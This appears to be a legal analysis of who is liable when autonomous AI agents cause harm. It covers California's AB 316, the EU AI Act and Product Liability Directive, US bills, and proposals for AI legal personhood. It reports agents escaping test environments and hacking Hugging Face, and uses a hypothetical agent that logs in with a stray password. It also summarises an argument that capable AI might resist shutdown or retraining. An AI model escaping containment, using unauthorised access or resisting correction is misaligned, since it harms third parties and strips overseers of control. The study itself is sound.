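The California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the last Assembly analysis of the bill, describes a hypothetical case. A company called XYZ skips several safety tests to save money and releases navigation software for driverless cars. The software misreads a road closure, and the car accelerates and badly injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian still has to prove negligence, which she can do by showing that a reasonable company would have tested for something as common as a road closure. XYZ can blame the carmaker for not fitting a manual override, but it cannot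 argue that the software's decision to accelerate was an independent cause.

Autonomy and foreseeability are harder to separate than this example suggests. The law allows a vendor to offer evidence that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did, but the action may have been unforeseeable because the agent chose its own methods. According to the same analysis, the bill seeks to stop defendants from arguing that an AI "acted unforeseeably". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already quoted that remark in May 2025, before the bill was amended to protect evidence on foreseeability, so a court should probably give it little weight.

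The privacy committee also asked whether the owner of a rogue AI would argue that the AI had acted outside the scope of its duties, as employers sometimes do about employees. The retailer could presumably tell a court that it never authorised the login, since that is evidence about its own instructions, but it could not argue that the agent's disobedience meant the login could not be attributed to anyone.

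Other defences have nothing to do with autonomy. In a lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT, OpenAI denied causing his death. It pointed to his earlier suicidal thoughts and to more than 100 occasions when the chatbot had told him to seek help (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). AB 316 would not prevent a company from disputing causation in this way. A company could also claim that the victim knowingly accepted the danger, although Chamberlain argues in *Risks Not Assumed* (2026) that courts should not apply that defence to harm from AI.

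The bill's other sponsor, the Children's Advocacy Institute, also worried about delay. It complained that courts had taken 25 years to hold Amazon's marketplace to the same product rules as a corner shop. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, another supporter, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, called the bill a small step because it does not make a plaintiff's case easier to prove.

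TechNet objected that the bill would create strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. The privacy committee answered that the basis of liability would stay the same, and the later amendment further weakens TechNet's objection. Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, made a stronger objection, that California was limiting defenses before deciding when plaintiffs may sue. AB 316 does remove a defense without specifying how courts should divide responsibility between a model's developer and the business that uses it. Legislators still passed the bill, and LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records final votes of 38–0 in the Senate and 78–0 in the Assembly.

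### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties before any harm occurs. Under the Act, the provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system for anything other than a personal, non-professional activity. The Act also covers importers and distributors, according to the law firm Cooley.

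EU law, like California's, includes autonomy in its definition of an AI system, but the heaviest duties depend on what the system is for. Systems count as high-risk if companies or public bodies use them in certain sensitive areas, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A simple program that scores job applicants can therefore be high-risk while a far more capable coding agent is not.

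| Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer of a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Assesses and reduces risks throughout the system's life | Follows the provider's instructions |
| Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Gives the oversight to competent, trained people |
| Builds in automatic logs | Keeps the logs for at least six months |
| Checks that the system meets the rules before sale and monitors it afterwards | Monitors the system and stops using it if a serious risk appears |

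One party's compliance does not reduce the other's duties. A provider breaks the rules if its system is impossible to oversee, and a deployer breaks them if it has no supervisors, however well the other party has met its own duties.

A deployer also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the retailer started using its purchasing agent to rank job applicants, it would take on all the provider's duties for that use. The vendor would no longer be the provider of that system, but would have to give the retailer the information and technical help it needed, unless the vendor had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

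Most of these duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, lists the new dates for high-risk systems. The law firm Cobalt confirms that the transparency duties kept their original date.

| Date | What starts to apply |
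|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into products |

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendment gave a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Providers of the most powerful models must already test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

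OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first cases to show how this works. Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026, writes that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month, after they disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) mentions that the Act's exemption for research could be an obstacle. The exemption covers testing before a model goes on the market, so it seems to fit OpenAI's unreleased model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale when it took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

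Even a very large fine would not compensate Hugging Face. The AI Act gives injured parties no right to damages, so they have to rely on liability law.

### The new Product Liability Directive

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring a new Product Liability Directive into their national law. It applies to products that reach the market after that date and replaces rules from 1985. Under both the old and new rules, a manufacturer is strictly liable for harm from a defective product. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

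The new directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, but exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider the effects of a product's ability to keep learning after release. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes, which is the opposite of what Matthias concluded about his office lift.

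Manufacturers also stay responsible for longer. They can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market, but not if the defect came from an update under their control or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes its manufacturer for liability purposes, much as a deployer can become a provider under the AI Act.

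The directive makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

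In most member states, manufacturers will probably still be able to escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A company could not rely on its own ignorance, since the standard covers everything that anyone knew. But the defence suits AI companies because they might argue that no existing testing method would have revealed a particular behaviour, and AI researchers often say that their methods are immature.

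Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property and data that the owner used only for business. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped with claims outside these limits. It covered fault-based claims and would have let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

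### Competing bills in Congress

The Trump administration also prefers liability to detailed safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law is enough, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). But Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, quoted in the same article, points out that nobody has settled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do. Members of Congress have proposed different answers.

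The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September, would make developers liable for AI systems as products. The bill's first finding is that AI systems "shift decision-making power and responsibility away from humans". The senators use this finding to support holding developers liable, not to argue that responsibility moves to autonomous AI. Hawley compared AI to a toy car. If the car breaks and injures a child, the parents can sue its maker (Senator Josh Hawley's office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025)).

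A claimant could win by proving that the developer designed the system carelessly, carelessly failed to give adequate warnings, or broke an express promise about the system. The developer would also be liable if the claimant proved that the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer had "exercised all possible care". The bill's definition of "design" includes unexpected skills and behaviours that appear in the system, so a developer could not argue that unplanned behaviour falls outside the design. A claim of careless design would still require proof that a reasonable alternative could have reduced a foreseeable risk.

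Deployers would usually face less liability than developers. A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Otherwise, a court would have to release it from the case if the developer was also a defendant and could pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could be held liable in its place. Developers could not use contracts to avoid these rules.

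The bill counts financial injury as harm, and its headings refer to harm to businesses, but it allows only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general to sue. The supplier in the purchasing case is a company, so it might have to persuade an attorney general to act. The blog Drug & Device Law (2025) criticises the bill's findings for stating that AI chatbots have caused teenagers' deaths, when no court had yet held an AI company liable for such a death.

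Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is simpler and stricter. It would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would also make it easier for third parties to sue. That would matter to the supplier, which never bought anything from the vendor. The act would cover harm more generally than Hawley and Murphy's bill, which deals with hacking. Trahan released the CLAIM Act in October 2026 as a discussion draft, so its terms may change before she introduces it.

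A law that assigns responsibility by role can also favour developers. The RISE Act, another Senate bill, would protect them from civil liability for their product's errors when a professional uses it to serve a client. According to Congress.wiki, the developer would have to publish the product's known limitations and keep them up to date, and would get no protection if it had been reckless. If a lawyer relied on court cases that a program had invented, only the lawyer would then be liable to the client. The rationale is that professionals have the training to notice errors. This is more convincing for a summary that a lawyer can check than for an agent that files documents overnight.

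### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore has not passed a comparable statute. IMDA's framework for agentic AI is voluntary guidance, although companies remain legally responsible for what their agents do. It recommends that companies assess and limit the risks before deploying an agent, make particular people accountable for it, put technical controls in place, and prepare its users.

Under IMDA's guidance, senior managers in a deploying company set the agent's permitted uses, product teams design and test its controls, security staff test its defences, and users learn when not to trust it. IMDA suggests that companies use contracts to divide duties between themselves. Contracts are more flexible than the EU's fixed roles, but a small retailer has little power to negotiate with a large AI company.

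Under Singapore's framework, unlike AB 316, a company's responsibilities increase with its agent's autonomy. A company that lets an agent work alone, with access to sensitive systems or the power to take irreversible actions, should limit the agent's access more tightly, monitor it more closely and require human approval at important points.

### Whether developers should be strictly liable

The American and European rules differ most in what an injured party has to prove.

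| Rule | Status | What the injured party must prove against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| AB 316 with ordinary negligence law | In force | Carelessness that caused foreseeable harm |
| Product Liability Directive | Due in national law by 9 December 2026 | A defect that caused the harm, with some presumptions to help |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in September 2025 | Carelessness, a broken promise or an unreasonably dangerous defect |
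| CLAIM Act | Draft of October 2026 | That the AI caused harm, but not that the developer lacked reasonable care |

Even strict liability for defects is fairly limited, because a product can cause harm without being defective. The CLAIM Act would apparently go further, and the debate is mostly about such broader rules.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is a leading advocate of strict liability for AI. Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The warning is right about cases where a company took every precaution a court would expect and its agent still did serious damage, but it is too pessimistic about cases where the company was careless, because the injured party could sue for negligence.

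*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) argues that courts in negligence cases look for a specific precaution that the defendant should have taken. With advanced AI, nobody may yet know what would make a system safe. The most important decision may be whether to release it at all, but courts seldom treat the decision to sell a product as negligent in itself.

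The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, proposes strict liability for catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems, as for other extremely hazardous activities. It stresses that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory. Here is an invented example of why this matters. Suppose that each year a purchasing agent has a 0.5% chance of causing a $90,000 loss to a third party. A monitoring program that costs $300 a year would cut the chance to 0.1%, reducing the expected loss by $360 a year.

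| | Cost of monitoring | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without monitoring | $0 | $450 | $450 |
| With monitoring | $300 | $90 | $390 |

The monitoring is worth buying because it prevents $360 of expected harm for $300. But if injured companies never learn that it was possible, they can't prove that a reasonable vendor would have used it. Under negligence law, the vendor can then skip the monitoring, save $300, and pay for none of the harm. Under strict liability, the vendor expects to pay $450 without the monitoring or $390 with it, so it buys the monitoring even if no court has heard of it. The $390 includes $90 for the harm that monitoring doesn't prevent, which gives the vendor a reason to look for something better.

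One drawback of strict liability for developers is that it could make deployers careless. If the vendor paid for every loss, the retailer would have little reason to restrict the agent's access, even if doing so would halve the risk. The vendor could require restrictions in its contracts or charge careless customers more, but it would have to know what each customer was doing. Eastland notes that developers and users both shape how a model behaves, which is a good reason not to make either pay for every loss.

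Another drawback is that useful products might never reach the market. A developer that pays for all the harm from its system but receives only part of the benefit may withhold a system that would do more good than harm. Chamber of Progress similarly predicted that a flood of claims under AB 316 would discourage investment. AB 316 created no new claims, so the prediction fits it poorly, but the worry is reasonable for the CLAIM Act, especially for small developers that could not afford insurance.

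Strict liability may also work least well for the disasters its supporters fear most. A company with $10 billion can't pay for $100 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it no more than a $10 billion loss would. Weil proposes requiring insurance and allowing punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to disaster. Heavy punitive damages after a contained accident would give an AI company a reason to prevent a much larger one. But juries would have to put a price on a catastrophe that did not happen, and their estimates could vary widely.

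The case for strict liability seems strongest where the harm is severe, only the developer could have prevented it, and the developer holds the evidence. It is weaker for an ordinary business loss that depended largely on what the deployer allowed the agent to do. For cases in between, the EU has a sensible compromise, which requires a defect but helps claimants prove it, though the victim gets nothing when a system was as safe as anyone could expect.

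### The purchasing agent in California and the EU

Suppose first that the supplier sues the vendor and the retailer in California. Neither can argue in its defense that the agent acted independently, but each can make other arguments.

| Argument | Allowed under AB 316? |
|---|---|
| Either company: the agent decided to log in by itself, so it caused the loss and we did not | No |
| Vendor: nobody could have expected the agent to use a stray password | Yes, but its own test results may contradict it |
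| Vendor: the retailer let the agent run unsupervised | Yes |
| Retailer: the vendor never told us about the test results | Yes |
| Either company: the supplier's own employee left the password in a shared file | Yes |

The supplier's negligence claim could fail whether or not AI was involved, because California courts often reject such claims for purely financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), for example, the state's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost income when a gas leak drove residents out of the area. The supplier would probably need to argue that the agent damaged its property by altering its records.

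If that succeeded, a jury might assign 50% of the fault to the vendor, 30% to the retailer and 20% to the supplier for leaving the password in the file. The supplier would recover 80% of its $90,000 loss, or $72,000. California makes negligent defendants jointly liable for economic losses, so the supplier could collect the full amount from either the vendor or the retailer. Those two would then divide the cost, with the vendor paying $45,000 and the retailer $27,000.

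The result could be very different if the vendor had tested the agent thoroughly and never seen it use a stray password, and the retailer had supervised it sensibly. Both companies could argue that they had taken reasonable care. AB 316 would not help the supplier, because the companies would be defending their own conduct rather than blaming the agent.

In the EU, the vendor would be the provider and the retailer the deployer. Buying supplies is not a high-risk use, so the duties to oversee the agent and keep its logs would not apply even after December 2027. The supplier could not claim under the Product Liability Directive, because it is a company and its loss is financial. It would have to bring a fault-based claim under national law, without the presumptions that the AI Liability Directive would have provided. Countries differ on whether such claims cover purely financial losses.

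A consumer would have a much better claim. Suppose a family buys a version of the agent released after 9 December 2026 to manage its shopping, and the agent deletes the family's photographs to make room for receipts. If the photographs cannot be recovered for free, the family could claim the cost of restoring them from the vendor without proving carelessness. The vendor could not reduce what it owed by blaming another company whose error contributed to the loss, although it could try to recover part of the money from that company afterwards.

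## Whether the AI agent itself could be liable

If the vendor and the retailer had both taken reasonable care, the supplier would probably recover nothing in California or the EU. Some lawyers and philosophers have suggested that the AI agent itself could pay for such harm. The agent would first have to become a legal person, meaning something that can hold rights and owe duties in its own name.

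### Legal persons and moral agents

A legal person can usually own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Human beings and companies are both legal persons. The Law Commission points out that India has given a form of legal personality to temples, and New Zealand to a river. It describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and duties, and legislators can choose a different bundle for each kind of person. For example, a company can own a factory but cannot marry.

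Legal personality does not require a mind. A court can fine a company even though the company feels no guilt. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *People and Persons* distinguishes people, who are members of the human species, from persons that the law creates. It credits the philosopher John Dewey with rejecting the search for a "real entity" behind a corporation a century ago. Whether an AI agent can be liable is therefore a separate question from whether it can deserve blame. A legislature could make the purchasing agent liable for the supplier's loss even if the agent has no moral understanding.

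Legal personality doesn't depend on degree of agency. A shell company with no staff is as much a legal person as Toyota, because both are registered. If legislators copied company law for AI agents, a vendor could make its agent a legal person by registering it, without having to prove that it was highly autonomous.

### The comparison with companies

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) compares AI systems with companies in detail. Economists explain a firm's behavior by treating it as an agent that pursues profit, and List thinks no other approach could explain it properly. He takes this as a provisional reason to believe that the firm really is an agent, distinct from its managers and shareholders. He applies the same reasoning to some AI systems, and even suggests that a company is a kind of AI that runs on people instead of electronics.

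List holds that an agent can be responsible only if it can make moral judgments and act on them, has the information it needs to judge its options, and controls which one it takes. He thinks a company can meet these conditions if, for example, it has an ethics committee that can change what the company does. He sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not meet them too, though he did not claim that any existing system did.

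List treats legal personality as a practical matter. A university can own buildings because this helps it educate people, not because the university has interests of its own that matter morally. He would give AI systems legal rights only if that served human beings, and perhaps other living creatures. He suspects it would not while AI systems have only limited autonomy.

He wants AI systems to bear responsibility mainly because the people involved may not bear enough of it between them. He compares this with the ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, where he would have held the company responsible as well as individuals. But the ferry case also suggests a simpler solution for AI. Since 2008, British courts have been able to convict a company of manslaughter for the way its senior managers organised its work. When an AI agent causes harm, there is usually a company behind it that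 courts could hold responsible in a similar way, and that company is already a legal person.

The comparison between AI agents and companies is weakest for sanctions. A fine influences a company because shareholders lose money and managers may lose their jobs. List acknowledges that companies consist of people, whereas people only design and operate AI systems. Taking money from an AI agent would change its behavior only if the agent was trying to keep the money.

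### Europe's "electronic persons"

The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robots asked the European Commission to consider creating, in the long run, a legal status under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots could be "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause" (quoted in List). Parliament also suggested compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and a register linking each robot to its fund, none of which would require making a robot a legal person.

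In 2018, more than 150 experts in AI, law, ethics and other fields replied with an open letter. According to the Law Commission's summary, they considered legal personality for robots ethically and legally inappropriate. They argued that a status modelled on human beings would give robots human rights, and that companies and trusts are a poor model because people manage them. The second argument isn't decisive, since a law could require every robot to have a human representative. But the law could then make that representative liable, which would leave little need for the robot to be a legal person.

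The Commission never proposed the new status. In 2020, Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

### Letting AI systems own property

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make a different case for legal rights. They are concerned with future AI systems that are at least as capable as humans and have goals that people do not share. Under current law, the owner of such a system could switch it off or retrain it at will, so the system would have a reason to resist and people would have a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein represent the problem as a game with these payoffs:

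| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. A peace agreement would not solve this, because a successful attack could leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI system designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades both have more than the 5,000 they could have gained by attacking. To make these trades, the AI would need the right to make contracts, to own what it earned, and to sue anyone who deliberately damaged it.

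The figure of 1,667 assumes that a trade in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting future trades would in general only increase the number needed, but that is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth a fraction δ of the one before it, an endless series of trades is worth

3 / (1 − δ)

This total exceeds 5,000 only if the value falls by less than 0.06% from one trade to the next. If it falls by 0.1%, the total can never exceed 3,000, and attacking yields more. An AI system that expected a newer model to take all its customers within a year might well discount the future more steeply than that.

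Salib and Goldstein's proposal matters for liability because an AI system with property rights has something to lose. A court could fine it in proportion to the violation or ban it from a market. Without such rights, they argue, threatening a system that already expects its owner to switch it off would achieve little. That may be true of the systems they have in mind, but nothing suggests that the purchasing agent wanted money for itself, so a fine would not deter it.

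An AI system could use its wealth to become dangerously powerful, so Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on buying weapons or political influence. They would base penalties on how much a violation helped the AI towards uncontrollable power, because the violation might not have harmed anyone yet. They would still rather grant rights too early than too late, and suggest granting them once AI systems can reliably use them for their own benefit. They compare systems that are not ready with children, who can usually cancel contracts they have made.

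### Legal duties without legal personality

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) also addresses AI agents that break the law, but it would give the agents duties without making them legal persons. Developers would design agents to obey a broad set of existing laws and to refuse illegal instructions. O'Keefe explains in a separate post that the law imposes duties on persons, so telling an AI agent to follow the law is at present a bit like saying that "cows should follow the law". *Law-Following AI* proposes that legislators impose duties on AI agents directly, and compares this change to the invention of corporate personhood.

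Salib and Goldstein contrast their proposal with that of O'Keefe and his colleagues, who want developers to train AI agents to be motivated to obey the law. Salib and Goldstein want the law to give AI systems outside incentives by allowing people to sue them. Training seems much better for the purchasing agent. If the vendor had trained the agent to treat a stray password as an employee should, the login might never have happened, in which case the supplier would not need to sue anyone.

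Once the harm has happened, though, a duty on the agent does not help the supplier much, because an agent that owns nothing cannot pay compensation. A breach by the agent could still support a claim against the retailer, by serving as the wrong that vicarious liability requires. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) also propose a solution short of legal personality, a legal fiction they call "operational agency".

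### Money, punishment and copies

An AI agent could pay compensation if the law required it to have a fund or insurance. List suggests that regulators should require something like this before they allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions. If the purchasing agent had a fund of $30,000 when it caused the supplier's $90,000 loss, the fund would cover only a third of that loss.

| Who is liable | Paid from the agent's fund | Paid by the companies | Supplier's shortfall |
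|---|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | $30,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| The agent and the companies, each for the whole loss | $30,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| The companies alone | $0 | $90,000 | $0 |

Making the agent liable as well as the companies gives the supplier no more than making the companies liable alone. The $30,000 in the fund would have had to come from the vendor or the retailer anyway, and it would help the supplier only if neither company was liable. A law could instead require the retailer to buy insurance that pays regardless of fault. Under a British Act of 2018, the insurer pays the victim when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, and the car does not have to be a legal person. List himself recommends strict liability for owners or operators when an AI system cannot be a responsible agent.

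Punishment raises a similar problem. A court could order someone to retrain the purchasing agent or withdraw it from use. This might protect the next supplier, but it would not deter an agent that did not care what happened to it. A court could also give the vendor the same order without holding the agent liable, just as British ministers will be able to suspend a self-driving car's authorisation.

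It is also unclear which AI would be the defendant. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and most of them may have been copies of the same model. If each copy were a separate legal person, its owner could delete the guilty one and start another. If the model were the legal person, banning it would affect every customer who was using it harmlessly.

Registration could solve part of this problem. The Law Commission notes that an English company must name its directors and the people with significant control over it, and must file annual accounts. It thinks AI systems with owners would probably need something similar. Registering each deployment, including the agent's instructions, permissions and fund, would make the most sense, because these determine what harm the agent can do and how much it can pay. But if the register names the people in control, the supplier can also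 use it to find out whom to sue.

Legal personality seems most useful for an agent that keeps running after its owner has died or disappeared. Even then, an older legal device, the lawsuit against property, might be enough. American courts can hear such a case when the property's owner is unknown or out of reach. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), for example, the court decided what should happen to the wine without judging the wine itself to be at fault. A legislature could similarly let injured parties claim the money in an ownerless agent's account.

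### The danger of a liability shield

In *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), Bryson, Diamantis and Grant warn that people could use electronic persons to avoid liability. A company could give its riskiest work to an AI agent with very little money and leave the agent liable for any harm. They cite the International Tin Council, which governments set up to stabilise the price of tin. It collapsed in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds, and Britain's highest court held that the member governments were not liable for its debts because the Council was a separate legal person.

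List replies that legal personality would not absolve the people who operate, authorise or design an AI system, any more than it absolves company directors of their own misconduct. That is true, but shareholders normally lose only what they have invested, so the corporate comparison also supports the critics. The Law Commission gives the risk of a liability shield as one reason against AI personality. It gives as one reason in favour that separating developers from liability could encourage innovation. Both reasons describe the same effect, because someone else has to bear the loss that a developer avoids.

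Legislators could prevent this by making the AI agent liable in addition to the companies, never instead of them. But that rule would also remove most of the commercial reason for making an AI agent a legal person.

### Where the law stands

No jurisdiction appears to have made an AI system liable for harm. In 2017, Saudi Arabia gave "citizenship" to a robot called Sophia, and the Shibuya district of Tokyo gave "residency" to an AI system. The Law Commission reports that some commentators regard both as publicity. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a recent statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, starts from the position that AI has no legal personality in English law and so cannot be legally responsible for harm. In Canada, a tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's mistake.

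The Law Commission is not sure that any current AI system is advanced enough for legal personality. It adds that if a future system had a duty to take reasonable care, a court would need to decide what to compare it with. A reasonable human professional might be the wrong standard for a system that is better than professionals at some parts of a job and worse at others.

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. A 2022 Idaho law denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment. Utah's 2024 law forbids public bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, land, water, plants and animals. These lists suggest that the legislators were at least as worried about campaigns for the rights of nature as about AI.

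Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from legal personhood. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that the state's legislators were unlikely to pass any AI regulation before their December deadline. In September 2026, Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill that would confirm that AI is not a person. According to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, the bill would also stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability.

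Kentucky's second provision may matter more than its first, the ban on AI personhood. The ban means that the purchasing agent cannot be liable to the supplier, but it does not determine who is. The vendor and the retailer could still argue that they are not liable because they had been careful.

Such a ban might also fail to stop software from running a legal person. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that, under some American business laws, a founder could set up a company, bind it to follow a program's decisions, and then leave. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this. If courts did, the supplier could sue the company, though it might have no money.
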